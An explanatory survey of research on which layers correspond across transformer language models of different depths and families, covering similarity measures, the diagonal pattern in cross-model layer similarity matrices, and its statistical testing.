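# Which layers correspond across language models of different depth and family

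## What it means for two layers to correspond

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. The number of layers varies between models. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16, its Llama 3.1 8B has 32 and its Llama 3.1 70B has 80, while Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42. Studying layer correspondence means asking which layer in one model matches which layer in another, and whether any rule predicts the match when different companies trained the models.

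Matching layers matters in practice because researchers build tools that attach to one layer of one model. One example is a probe, a small classifier that detects from a model's internal numbers whether the model is about to answer wrongly. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that such a tool does not work directly on a successor or a competitor's model. Anyone who wants to transfer it has to decide which of the new model's layers to attach it to.

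### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer starts by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token of the text. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Inside a layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's vector into scores for each possible next token.

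Each layer adds an update to a token's vector, so the vector after layer ℓ is the token's embedding plus the updates from layers 1 to ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. "Layer" here means one whole block, attention and feed-forward network together, and a layer's activation is the residual-stream vector at the block's output. The activations of neighbouring layers differ by a single update, so a layer that matches layer 20 of another model will often match layers 19 and 21 nearly as well.

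Two models with different tokenizers may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their vectors do not match one to one. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing only the final token of each text, and much of the later work does the same. The final token is also the only one with access to the whole text, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

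### Why the raw numbers do not line up

When two models process the same sentence, layer 10 of each outputs a list of numbers. The lists may differ in length, since residual streams range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Even lists of equal length are hard to compare directly, because the axes are arbitrary.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers that use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length. Suppose we multiply the embeddings and every layer's output by an orthogonal matrix Q (any rotation or reflection), and multiply by the inverse of Q wherever a layer or the final unembedding takes its input from the stream. The stream then holds xQ wherever it used to hold x. Q doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm rescales it by the same amount as before, and each layer undoes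 Q before its own nonlinear step. The new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible text, though its activations look completely different number by number. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so depends on the axes, but the paper shows how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights. The stream's width is also partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to rectangular matrices, which rewrite the same function with a wider stream.

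The symmetry holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a whole trained model at random and found only tiny changes in its prediction error. They also found that in a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 with extreme values, which the theory does not predict. The most likely cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Training can therefore make some coordinates differ from the rest, but that gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 of one model to mean the same thing as coordinate 300 of another.

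### Three senses of correspondence

If the numbers themselves are not comparable, "these two layers correspond" needs another meaning, and the literature uses at least three.

- **Shared geometry.** The two layers arrange inputs alike: texts that lie close together in one lie close together in the other.
- **Mappability.** A simple fitted map, usually a linear one, computes the activations of one layer from those of the other.
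- **Interchangeability.** An activation from one model, after a suitable map, can replace the activation at a layer of the other model in mid-run, and the second model goes on working. Researchers call this model stitching.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, give an example of shared geometry. They found the ten nearest neighbours of a web article about an ice-climbing series among 2,047 other web texts, once in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and once in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Seven of the ten were the same in both layers. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, and many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

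Two layers can share the same geometry without doing the same job, so one can't necessarily stand in for the other. The rotated copy of a model has exactly the same geometry as the original, but pasting its activations into the original without rotating them back would give the later layers inputs they can't use. A good map fixes that problem, but the geometry can also match closely when information is missing, because distances between texts depend mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a direction with a thousandth of the total variance records whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Erasing it would barely change the distances, but it would remove the information the later layers need to choose between "is" and "are". A fitted linear map has the same weakness, because least squares also puts most weight on the directions with the most variance.

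Whether two layers correspond also depends on the texts used to compare them, since the layers can agree on easy inputs and differ on unusual ones. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) conclude that one cannot in general expect similar activations and similar behaviour to go together. Models with near-identical outputs may also produce them through quite different activations.

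### Candidate rules

The relative depth of a layer is its number divided by the number of layers in its model, so layer 8 of 32 has relative depth 0.25 and the last layer of any model has relative depth 1. Suppose someone has a probe for layer 8 of a 32-layer model and wants the matching layer in an 80-layer model. Three fixed rules give very different answers.

| Rule | Layer 1 of 32 | Layer 8 of 32 | Layer 32 of 32 |
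|---|---|---|---|
| Same count from the bottom | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Same count from the top | 49 | 56 | 80 |
| Same relative depth | 2.5, so 2 or 3 | 20 | 80 |

Counting from the bottom, layer 8 of a 32-layer model corresponds to layer 8 of an 80-layer model. Counting from the top, it corresponds to layer 56, since both have 24 layers above them. By relative depth, it corresponds to layer 20, since both are a quarter of the way up.

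Each rule makes a different assumption about the extra layers in a deeper model. Matching layers by their count from the bottom assumes that early processing takes a fixed number of layers and that a deeper model adds new stages at the end, so layers 33 to 80 of the larger model have no counterpart. Matching by the count from the top assumes that the new stages come at the start, which leaves layers 1 to 48 unmatched. Matching by relative depth assumes that the extra layers are spread evenly, with two and a half layers of the larger model for each layer of the smaller. According to Sudakov and colleagues, most earlier work on transferring tools fixed the rule in advance, assuming relative depth or, less often, the count from the top.

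A looser rule keeps the layers in order but lets the amount of stretching vary across the stack. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of geometries as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. In one of their comparisons, between Llama 3.1 70B with 80 layers and Mistral 7B with 32, the early layers matched almost one to one and the compression came in the middle. On that pattern, layer 8 of Mistral would correspond to a Llama layer much nearer to 8 than to 20.

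The remaining possibility is that no fixed rule exists because the match depends on the pair of models, or even on the text. Sudakov and colleagues trained a small network to predict, for each prompt, how much every layer of one model should contribute to reconstructing each layer of another. The maps were broadly ascending but curved away from the straight line when the models' depths differed, and each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers. Versions restricted to one map for all prompts did worse. These results are some evidence for an uneven stretch and against any single fixed table, but good reconstruction is evidence only that one model's activations can be mapped to the other's.

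### Scoring a pair of layers

Researchers test the rules by scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other and putting the scores in a similarity matrix. The matrix for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B has 32 rows and 42 columns. A matrix has a diagonal pattern if scores are higher along the line from the pair of first layers to the pair of last layers than elsewhere.

Most comparisons use one of four scores, each computed from both models' activations on the same n texts. X is the table of activations at one model's layer, with a row per text and a column per coordinate, and Y is the corresponding table for the other model's layer. Each column's average is subtracted first, though usually not for mutual k-NN. For any table A, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

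| Score | Formula | Changes of coordinates it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (centered kernel alignment), linear form | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling of either layer |
| RSA (representational similarity analysis) | Correlation between the distances d(i, j) in X and in Y, over all pairs of texts | The same, if d is straight-line distance |
| Mutual k-NN | Average over texts of (neighbours in common) / k | Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, if cosine defines the neighbours |
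| Linear predictivity | 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖² | Shift of either layer; any invertible linear change of X, but only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling of Y |

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables, one for each layer, that hold the inner products between all pairs of texts. RSA compares tables of distances in much the same way, but the choice of distance matters. The original version, from neuroscience, measured the similarity of two inputs by their correlation across coordinates, which can change under rotation.

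Linear predictivity depends on direction. Layer 8 may predict layer 20 well while layer 20 predicts layer 8 badly, for instance because layer 20 has dropped some information. Linear predictivity is also unaffected by any linear change of X. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that no score with this property can distinguish between layers at least as wide as the number of texts, provided their activations have full rank. With that many coordinates, a linear map can fit anything, so a fair test has to fit the map on some texts and score it on others. The paper argues that a score should ignore only rotations and uniform rescaling, partly because the relative sizes of directions are similar across separately trained networks. CKA, which meets this standard, could identify the same layer in networks trained from different random starting points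 where older scores failed.

Wolfram and Schein take mutual k-NN from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). It can be worked out by hand for two hypothetical layers that each place a text at a point on a line, using ordinary distance and k = 2.

| Text | Position in X | Two nearest in X | Position in Y | Two nearest in Y | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, C | 2 |
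| B | 1 | A, C | 2 | A, C | 2 |
| C | 3 | A, B | 5 | B, D | 1 |
| D | 7 | C, E | 6 | B, C | 1 |
| E | 12 | C, D | 20 | C, D | 2 |

The layers have 8 neighbours in common out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.8. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives the average score expected for unrelated layers as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of texts. That average is 0.5 in this example, but only about 0.005 with ten neighbours among 2,048 texts. If text E in Y moves from 20 to 200, every text keeps its two nearest neighbours and the score stays at 0.8. RSA on the same points falls from 0.86 to 0.76 because it uses the distances themselves.

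Even scores that ignore the same changes of coordinates can disagree. Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven language models at the last layer, using four measures that all ignore rotation and uniform rescaling. The measures' rankings of model pairs had an average correlation of only 0.35 on a commonsense task and 0.65 on a coding task. Any claim that two layers match should therefore specify the score used.

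### Order, proportion and strength

The question "Do early layers match early layers?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Order is whether deeper layers in one model match deeper layers in the other. Proportion is whether matched layers have the same relative depth. Strength is how high the matched layers score on similarity.

Matching layers by relative depth also keeps them in order, apart from rounding, but layers can be matched in order without being at the same relative depth. For example, pairing layers that have the same number preserves order, but every pair differs in relative depth if one model has more layers. For the ice-climbing article, two pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are in order, but only the second pair is at nearly the same relative depth. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma had seven neighbours in common, at relative depths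 of 0.31 and 0.48, while layers 30 and 40 had six in common, at 0.94 and 0.95.

Layers of two models can score as highly similar without matching up by depth. When Wolfram and Schein replaced web text with strings of random characters, early and late layers of different models all scored as similar to one another, apparently because they all grouped the strings by their last few characters. The similarity matrix had high scores but no diagonal. A matrix can also have low scores throughout, with the highest of them still running along the diagonal.

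## Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another

A full similarity matrix can test all the candidate rules together, because it also contains the layer pairs that each rule excludes. A high score between layer 8 of one model and layer 20 of another is of little use without the scores of layer 8 with layers 5, 35 and 60. Filling in the whole matrix also takes fairly little compute, because each model processes the texts once and the rest is arithmetic on stored activations.

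### BERT and its contemporaries

Researchers have mostly drawn such matrices for a single network, or for copies of one network trained from different random starting points. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) instead compared language models of different designs, with between 3 and 24 layers. The original ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. Most of the others are transformers trained on different tasks. GPT and GPT-2 predict the next token, BERT fills in masked words, and XLNet predicts the words of a text in shuffled orders.

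Wu and colleagues ran all the models on the same part of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. The models' tokenizers split words differently, so they kept one vector per word, taken at the word's last token. This gave them matching rows across models, one per word, whereas most later studies have one row per text.

Under CKA, models from one family resembled each other more than they resembled models from other families. Wu and colleagues note that a family's shared training data could explain this. But untrained GPT-2 models also resembled one another more than they resembled untrained XLNet models, so part of the resemblance comes from the design alone. The training task seems to matter too. A version of ELMo that kept its original training task but used transformer layers resembled GPT more than it resembled BERT or XLNet.

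The diagonal most relevant to depth appeared in a heatmap comparing BERT-base, which has 12 layers, with BERT-large, which has 24. Judging by eye, Wu and colleagues took it as evidence that layers at the same relative depth are more alike than layers at different relative depths. A corner-to-corner line does fit relative depth better than counting from the first layer or from the last, since either count leaves half of BERT-large's layers without a partner. But the two models share a developer and a training task, so the comparison is weak evidence about models from different companies.

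The relative-depth rule was less reliable across families. It failed badly for XLNet, whose lower layers were most similar to BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues guessed that XLNet's unusual training task was responsible. Parallel work on language tasks gave this some support, since BERT mostly needed features from its higher layers to do well, while XLNet needed only its lower and middle layers. If the guess is right, the exception may not apply to current models, nearly all of which learn to predict the next token. It does suggest that matching layers by depth depends on the models having learned similar tasks.

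### The same comparison on 24 open models

Wolfram and Schein ran the comparison on 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. The models come from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Mistral, Microsoft (Phi) and the Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon). One of them, Falcon Mamba 7B, is a state-space model rather than a transformer. It carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens.

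Wolfram and Schein ran each model on 2,048 texts drawn at random from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, and recorded the output of every layer at the last token of each text. They then used mutual k-NN, with cosine distance and ten neighbours, to score every pair of layers with one layer from each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B this way gives 1,344 scores.

Twenty-four models make 276 pairs, 216 of which are between models from different developers. The pairs are not independent evidence, because each model appears in 23 of them and the list includes four base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

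All 276 matrices had a diagonal pattern. This requires matching layers in different models to have similar geometry, and layers at different depths within one model to have different geometry. If all of a model's layers had the same geometry, the whole matrix would be equally bright. For example, the ice-climbing article's ten nearest neighbours in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B included none of its ten nearest in layer 30. For Llama and Gemma, the pattern also held when k, the number of neighbours, was set to several values other than ten. These included k = 1, where the score is the share of texts that have the same nearest neighbour in both layers.

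### The statistical test

To check that the diagonals weren't due to chance, Wolfram and Schein defined "near the diagonal" in a way that works for matrices that aren't square. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, then layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one are near the diagonal when j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m. These cells form a slanted band across the matrix. For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein subtracted the average score outside the band from the average score inside it. The difference was positive for all 276 pairs of models.

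An ordinary t-test overstates the evidence for this difference (its largest p-value is 8 × 10⁻⁷) because it assumes that the cells are independent measurements, which they clearly aren't. All 42 cells in one row of the Llama and Gemma matrix use the same Llama layer, and neighbouring rows use layers that differ by one update. Scores in such a matrix vary smoothly, so a single patch of high scores could fall on the band by chance and be counted as hundreds of separate confirmations.

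Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap. It goes like this:

1. Take overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells from the real matrix, wrapping around at the edges so that every cell is equally likely to appear.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and tile them into a new matrix of the original size.
3. Compute the difference between the inside and the outside of the band in this scrambled matrix.
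4. Repeat 100,000 times and count how often the scrambled difference is at least as large as the real one.

Placing the blocks at random preserves the resemblance between neighbouring scores within each block but removes any pattern running across the whole matrix. For most pairs of models, none of the 100,000 scrambled matrices matched the real difference. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.0048, rising to 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10 cells. This rise is not surprising because larger blocks leave fewer pieces to shuffle. The smallest matrix, for a 16-layer and an 18-layer model, holds only about four of these blocks.

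The claim is that every pair has the pattern, and even the highest of the 276 p-values is below 0.05. Chance would normally produce a few low p-values in that many tests, but a few would not be enough to support a claim about every pair.

A scrambled matrix represents two models with no overall correspondence, not two untrained models. Wolfram and Schein report no comparison with untrained models. An untrained network also builds up a running sum layer by layer, so depth might produce some ordering without any learning, and the bootstrap can't rule that out.

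### What the test can and cannot decide

The band contains exactly the cells that can occur when each of the shallower model's m layers is paired with a different one of the deeper model's n layers, in ascending order. The j − 1 layers below layer j must each have a different, lower partner, so layer j's partner can't be lower than layer j of the deeper model. The m − j layers above it must each have a different, higher partner, so its partner can't be higher than layer j + n − m. Every cell within these limits occurs in some such pairing.

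The test compares the cells that a one-to-one, order-preserving match could use with the cells that no such match could use. The usable cells form a band. Matching layers by counting from the bottom follows the band's lower edge, and counting from the top follows its upper edge. Matching by relative depth starts near the lower edge and ends on the upper one. A bright band is therefore compatible with all three rules.

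How much the band excludes depends on the difference in depth. It contains n − m + 1 cells for each layer of the shallower model, so it covers (n − m + 1)/n of the matrix.

| Deeper and shallower model | Layers | Share of cells in the band | Middle layer of the shallower model | Partners the band allows | Partner by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 32 and 32 | 3% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
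| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 42 and 32 | 26% | 16 | 16 to 26 | 21 |
| Falcon 40B and Llama 3.1 8B | 60 and 32 | 48% | 16 | 16 to 44 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B | 80 and 32 | 61% | 16 | 16 to 64 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B | 80 and 16 | 81% | 8 | 8 to 72 | 40 |

When two models have the same number of layers, the test is hard to pass because the band is a single line of cells, but all three rules give the same answer. The rules give different answers when the depths are very different, but the band is then so wide that passing only requires the two far corners of the matrix to be darker than the rest. For the 80-layer and 32-layer models, those corners pair early layers of one model with late layers of the other.

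Even at equal depth, passing the test does not show that the order holds layer by layer. Two 32-layer models could each have just two groups of identical layers, 1 to 16 and 17 to 32, with the groups matching across the models. Every cell on the diagonal would then score high, but only 48% of the other cells would, so the average on the diagonal would be well above the average off it. Yet layer 3 of one model would match layer 14 of the other exactly as well as it matched layer 3. The real matrices appear from the plots to have finer structure than this, but comparing the averages doesn't measure it.

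In every pair of models tried, the early layers of one model resembled the early layers of the other more than its late layers, and late layers likewise resembled late layers more than early ones. The test therefore supports a coarse order, but choosing between the rules would require comparing the scores along the three lines directly.

### Whether the match is proportional

For each layer of one model, Wolfram and Schein also found the best-scoring layer of the other and plotted its relative depth. They report that the best match is not far from equal relative depth in any pair of models, though they do not quantify "far". This is better evidence for proportion than the bootstrap, because the best match could have landed anywhere, inside the band or outside it. They also resized all the matrices to squares and averaged them, and the average has a clear diagonal too. Averaging can hide exceptions,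 however, because a curve that bends upward in one pair of models cancels one that bends downward in another.

Their own examples fit the proportional rule less well than one might expect. The ice-climbing example pairs layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Strict proportion gives layer 13, while matching layers by their distance from the top gives layer 20. The example also pairs layer 30 with layer 40, which again have the same number of layers above them, though proportion gives nearly the same answer, layer 39. Both pairs therefore lie on the edge of the band.

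This example neither refutes nor supports strict proportion. It shows only that two layers can agree well when they are 17 percentage points apart in depth. Wolfram and Schein chose the pairs as illustrations and do not say that layer 20 is the best match for layer 10. Layer 13 might well share eight or nine of the ten neighbours instead of seven.

The early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B match nearly one-to-one, which departs from proportion in the opposite direction. Wolfram and Schein say that such a match generally holds across models for the first 15 to 20 layers. Taken literally, this means that layer 15 of Mistral (47% of the way up) would match layer 15 of Llama (19% of the way up). Under strict proportion, it would match layer 37 or 38 of Llama.

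If the first 15 layers match one to one, Llama has 65 layers left to match Mistral's 17, or almost four for each, compared with two and a half over the whole stack. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the middle layers, where this compression happens, do more abstract and optional work. The late layers of both models are fairly similar to each other, so the diagonal blurs and the best match for any one late layer is poorly determined.

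The claim that layers match one to one for a stretch of 15 or 20 layers is hard to reconcile with the claim that no pair of models strays far from proportional matching. Both can be roughly true for models with 32 and 42 layers, where layer 15 of the smaller model would match layer 15 of the larger under the first claim and layer 20 under the second. They can't both be true for models with 32 and 80 layers, unless "far" is meant loosely or the one-to-one stretch is shorter than stated. Someone moving a probe from layer 15 of Mistral to Llama 3.1 70B would have to choose between two layers more than 20 apart.

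In a comparison within one family, the best match also fell short of proportional depth. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with Gemma 2 9B, which has 42, using features extracted from each layer by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. On one of its measures, the highest-scoring pair was layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Proportional depth would match layer 14 of the smaller model with layer 23 of the larger, and counting from the bottom would match it with layer 14. Layer 19 is about halfway between, as expected if the early layers match nearly one to one and each later layer of the smaller model corresponds to more than one layer of the larger. However, this is only one pair, and neighbouring pairs scored nearly as high.

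Relative depth seems to be a decent first guess at which layers correspond when two models have similar numbers of layers. As the difference in layer count grows, the guess gets worse in the lower half of the stack, where the matching layer in the deeper model is probably lower than relative depth suggests.

### Whether the diagonal depends on the score

Mutual k-NN looks only at each text's closest neighbours. Wolfram and Schein say that several earlier studies found no diagonal because they used measures that did not reveal one. They claim only that some property of the activations follows the diagonal pattern, not that mutual k-NN is the correct measure of similarity.

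CKA gives a different impression of how much the layers within a model differ. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a study of compressing models by merging layers, computes CKA between every pair of layers within each of 13 models, including Qwen 3, SmolLM3, Llama and Gemma 2. The similarity matrices show the expected blocks of similar layers along the diagonal, but also high similarity between early and late layers.

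High CKA between layers within one model limits how much the scores can vary when that model is compared with another. CKA is a cosine, so the angle between two layers can't exceed the sum of their angles to a third. Suppose an early layer of model A has a CKA of 0.95 with both a late layer of A and an early layer of model B. Each score corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the late layer of A and the early layer of B can be at most about 36 degrees apart, which means a CKA of at least 0.80. A model whose early and late layers look alike will therefore tend to produce a low-contrast matrix with any other model, however well the layers correspond in other respects.

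CKA can still show a diagonal, as it did for the two BERT models. But if a study using CKA finds no diagonal, the depths may still correspond. The CKA scores may only reflect the broad differences between texts, which layers at all depths represent similarly.

### Texts that weaken or remove the diagonal

Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison on film reviews, Wikipedia introductions, books in English and German, exam questions and a set of instructions. Film reviews and similar web text gave much the same diagonal. Other inputs changed the pattern, which helps narrow down what the diagonal depends on.

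The most extreme inputs were random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. They removed the diagonal because early and late layers grouped them by their endings. A rough calculation shows how easily this produces high scores. With about 90 possible characters, about 22 of the other 2,047 strings end in the same character as any given string. If two layers each had ten neighbours drawn at random from those 22, they would share four or five of them, whereas unrelated layers would share almost none. Middle layers did not group the strings by their endings, and they were dissimilar between models.

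The diagonal therefore needs texts with enough structure for the layers to process in stages. If stacking layers automatically produced the diagonal, random strings would show it too. This partly answers the worry about untrained networks, but an untrained network might still order real texts in a way that it can't apply to random ones.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) used RSA to measure agreement among 16 models, mainly at the second-to-last layer. Sentences with one word replaced by a made-up word scored about 0.48, shuffled lists of real words 0.38, sentences in which all the content words were made up 0.34, and lists of made-up words 0.31. So a good deal of agreement remains when the input means nothing, as it did for random strings. In Wu and Khosla's own test sentences, natural text had a larger advantage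 in later layers than in the first. Agreement between first layers seems to require little more than giving the models the same characters.

Wolfram and Schein also gave one model English passages from books and the other model the German translations. Translation removes most of the shared spelling and wording, so two layers could agree only if they grouped passages by something that survives it. The scores were lower than for a single language, but the diagonal was still weakly visible. Middle layers matched middle layers better than they matched early or late ones. Some of the correspondence evidently concerns meaning, or at least topic, but that part is weak by this measure.

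In a third case, Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. Both had 42 layers and started from the same weights. On web text, the diagonal was strong at every depth, but on prompts containing instructions, the later layers of the two versions were much less alike. Similarly, Wu and colleagues had found that training BERT and XLNet on a specific task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, changed the top layers most.

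Wolfram and Schein offer two explanations. Late layers may do the work that instruction tuning targets, or Gemma's developers may have trained only the late layers. One would expect the same result in other models if the first explanation is right, but the result would be peculiar to Gemma if the second is. Either way, a layer match found on news articles may fail on the prompts where a transferred probe will run, so the texts used to find the match should resemble those prompts.

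### Newer model families

The newest models on Wolfram and Schein's list date from 2024, and none are from the Qwen, OLMo or Pythia families. Studies from 2026 cover these families, but with designs that answer somewhat different questions.

Sudakov and colleagues come closest to testing these rules directly. Besides learning a full map between models, they fixed the layer pairs in advance and learned only the rest of the map. When they mapped from a bigger model to a smaller one, relative depth scored 0.757 on one retrieval measure and counting from the top scored 0.759. On another, relative depth scored 0.918 and counting from the top 0.874. The fully learned maps beat both rules, scoring 0.847 and 0.958 respectively on the two measures. The two rules may not have been tested on exactly the same pairs of models, because counting from the top only works if the source has at least as many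 layers as the target. Even so, the difference would probably be larger if relative depth were right and counting from the top were wrong.

They also tried weighting the layers by CKA, which meant scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other. This did worse than either fixed rule, scoring 0.634 and 0.561 on the same two measures, probably because, as noted above, CKA rates too many pairs of layers as similar to single out the right ones.

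*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) studied 23 base models from Qwen 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, which make 207 cross-family pairs. It mainly compared the directions at each layer that most increase a model's tendency to produce a given word, rather than activations. The comparison used 16 evenly spaced layers from each model, matched by relative depth. Average CKA was well above the shuffled-word baseline at all depths, and late in the stack it reached 0.78, against a baseline of 0.002. This extends the finding of agreement to newer families that Wolfram and Schein did not cover. Because the averages cover only matched depths, they can't show whether these families also have the diagonal pattern, in which layers at matched depths are more similar than layers at mismatched depths.

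The same limitation makes a less favourable result hard to interpret. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared four small transformers from different organisations and one Mamba model, a state-space model like Falcon Mamba, at five relative depths. Agreement was above chance at every depth, but among the layers above the embedding it was weakest a quarter of the way up. They concluded that the middle layers of these models are too individual for layer-by-layer matching to mean much. But the middle layers may have close counterparts at other relative depths. The transformers have between 16 and 28 layers, and the Mamba model has 48. If early layers match nearly one to one, layer 4 of the shallowest model would correspond roughly to layer 4 of the Mamba model, but equal relative depth pairs it with layer 12. Comparing layers only at equal relative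 depth would then make the models look less alike than they are.

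## How strongly early, middle and late layers agree

Layers can match in order and still agree only weakly. Suppose the early layers of two models score 0.2 with each other and 0.05 with the other model's late layers, while the late layers score 0.8 with each other. The order is then perfect, but the early layers arrange texts quite differently in the two models, so saying only that "early layers match early layers" would mislead readers about how strongly they agree.

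Researchers disagree much more about how strongly layers correspond than about the order in which they correspond. Some find that the correspondence weakens with depth, some that it strengthens, and some that it dips in the middle layers, while others find no clear trend.

### Conflicting trends over depth

The comparisons below used different models, texts and scores. They paired layers only at equal relative depth, except in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Wolfram and Schein.

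| Comparison | Score | Trend from early to late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Several, one vector per word | Falls |
| Wolfram and Schein | Mutual k-NN, last token | Roughly flat |
| Wu and Khosla | RSA, average over tokens | Falls overall |
| Wu and Khosla, same sentences | Linear predictivity, average over tokens | Rises through the middle layers |
| Gabriel and colleagues | RSA, average over tokens | 0.90 to 0.93 at the embeddings, 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle, about 0.65 at the last layer |
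| Murphy and Brostow | CKA between word directions | Rises from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% depth |

Whether agreement rises or falls with depth can depend on the score used to measure it. On their general sample of sentences, Wu and Khosla found that RSA declined with depth while linear predictivity rose through the middle layers. Procrustes, a fitted map that can only rotate and reflect, also rose. The scores may differ because RSA uses the rank order of all distances, whereas the success of a fitted map depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. A linear map can also stretch and shrink directions, which lets it undo differences in how much weight two models give to the same information, but this wouldn't explain the rise in Procrustes.

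The models' training tasks probably matter too. Half of Wu and Khosla's 16 models are BERT-style encoders, trained to fill in masked words or on related tasks. The other half predict the next token, so only 28 of the 120 possible pairs join two next-token predictors. Models that receive the same words but are trained on different tasks should become less alike towards the output. Wu and colleagues also mixed training tasks and found the lower layers more alike. The three comparisons restricted to next-token predictors found no such steady fall. This is only a pattern across a handful of studies, but it suggests that the fall is weak evidence about current language models.

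### Directions that promote words

The rising trend comes from a measure that works backwards from the output. Murphy and Brostow start from the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Token t's row, u, is the final-layer direction that raises the token's score. They then ask which direction at an earlier layer ℓ would have the same effect after passing through the layers in between.

To find out, they compute a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final-layer vector changes when each number at layer ℓ changes slightly. They add up the effects on the current token and all later ones, and average over many passages of text. Calling the averaged table J, the direction they want is

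v = Jᵀu.

Among all small changes of a given size at layer ℓ, a change along v raises the token's score most, on average. Computing v for 1,456 common words gives each layer 1,456 directions. Murphy and Brostow subtract the average direction, compute the cosine between every pair of directions, and use CKA to compare the resulting tables from two models. If "dog" and "puppy" have similar directions in one model, they should have similar directions in the other.

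The average CKA between models of different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to about 0.78, where it levelled off between 60% and 87% depth. Mutual k-NN with ten neighbours also rose. Larger models agreed somewhat more, but most of the gain came below a billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models scored lower than the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71.

Much of this agreement is already in the unembedding matrices, which score 0.64 when compared directly, higher than the first layer's 0.50. After Murphy and Brostow removed the part of each table that the unembedding could predict, the agreement between the remainders still rose with depth, but only from 0.40 to 0.54. When they removed what word co-occurrence statistics could predict, the late score fell only to 0.72, so the late agreement evidently reflects more than which words appear together.

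Early layers can score low on this measure and high on activations because they can hold similar information while influencing the output in less similar ways. First-layer activations depend on the input words, which are the same for both models. The effect of a first-layer change on the output also depends on every later layer, so any difference between the models' later layers can alter that effect.

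None of this tests the order of layers, because Murphy and Brostow pair layers at unequal depths only when they transfer directions between a language model and an image model.

### What the first layers share

Wu and Khosla tested what agreement between models depends on by changing the text given to one of them, using 750 sentences. One model received the intact sentence, while the other received the same sentence, a paraphrase, the same words in random order, or a shuffled list of only the content words. At the second-to-last layer, RSA was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases, 0.22 for scrambled sentences and 0.21 for word lists. Paraphrasing therefore reduced late-layer agreement much less than scrambling the word order did.

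At the first layer, agreement was nearly as strong for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, and stronger than for paraphrases. Within the early layers, agreement became stronger for paraphrases than for scrambled sentences, and the gap widened through the middle of the network. So the strong agreement between first layers depends mainly on which words are present, and hardly at all on how they combine.

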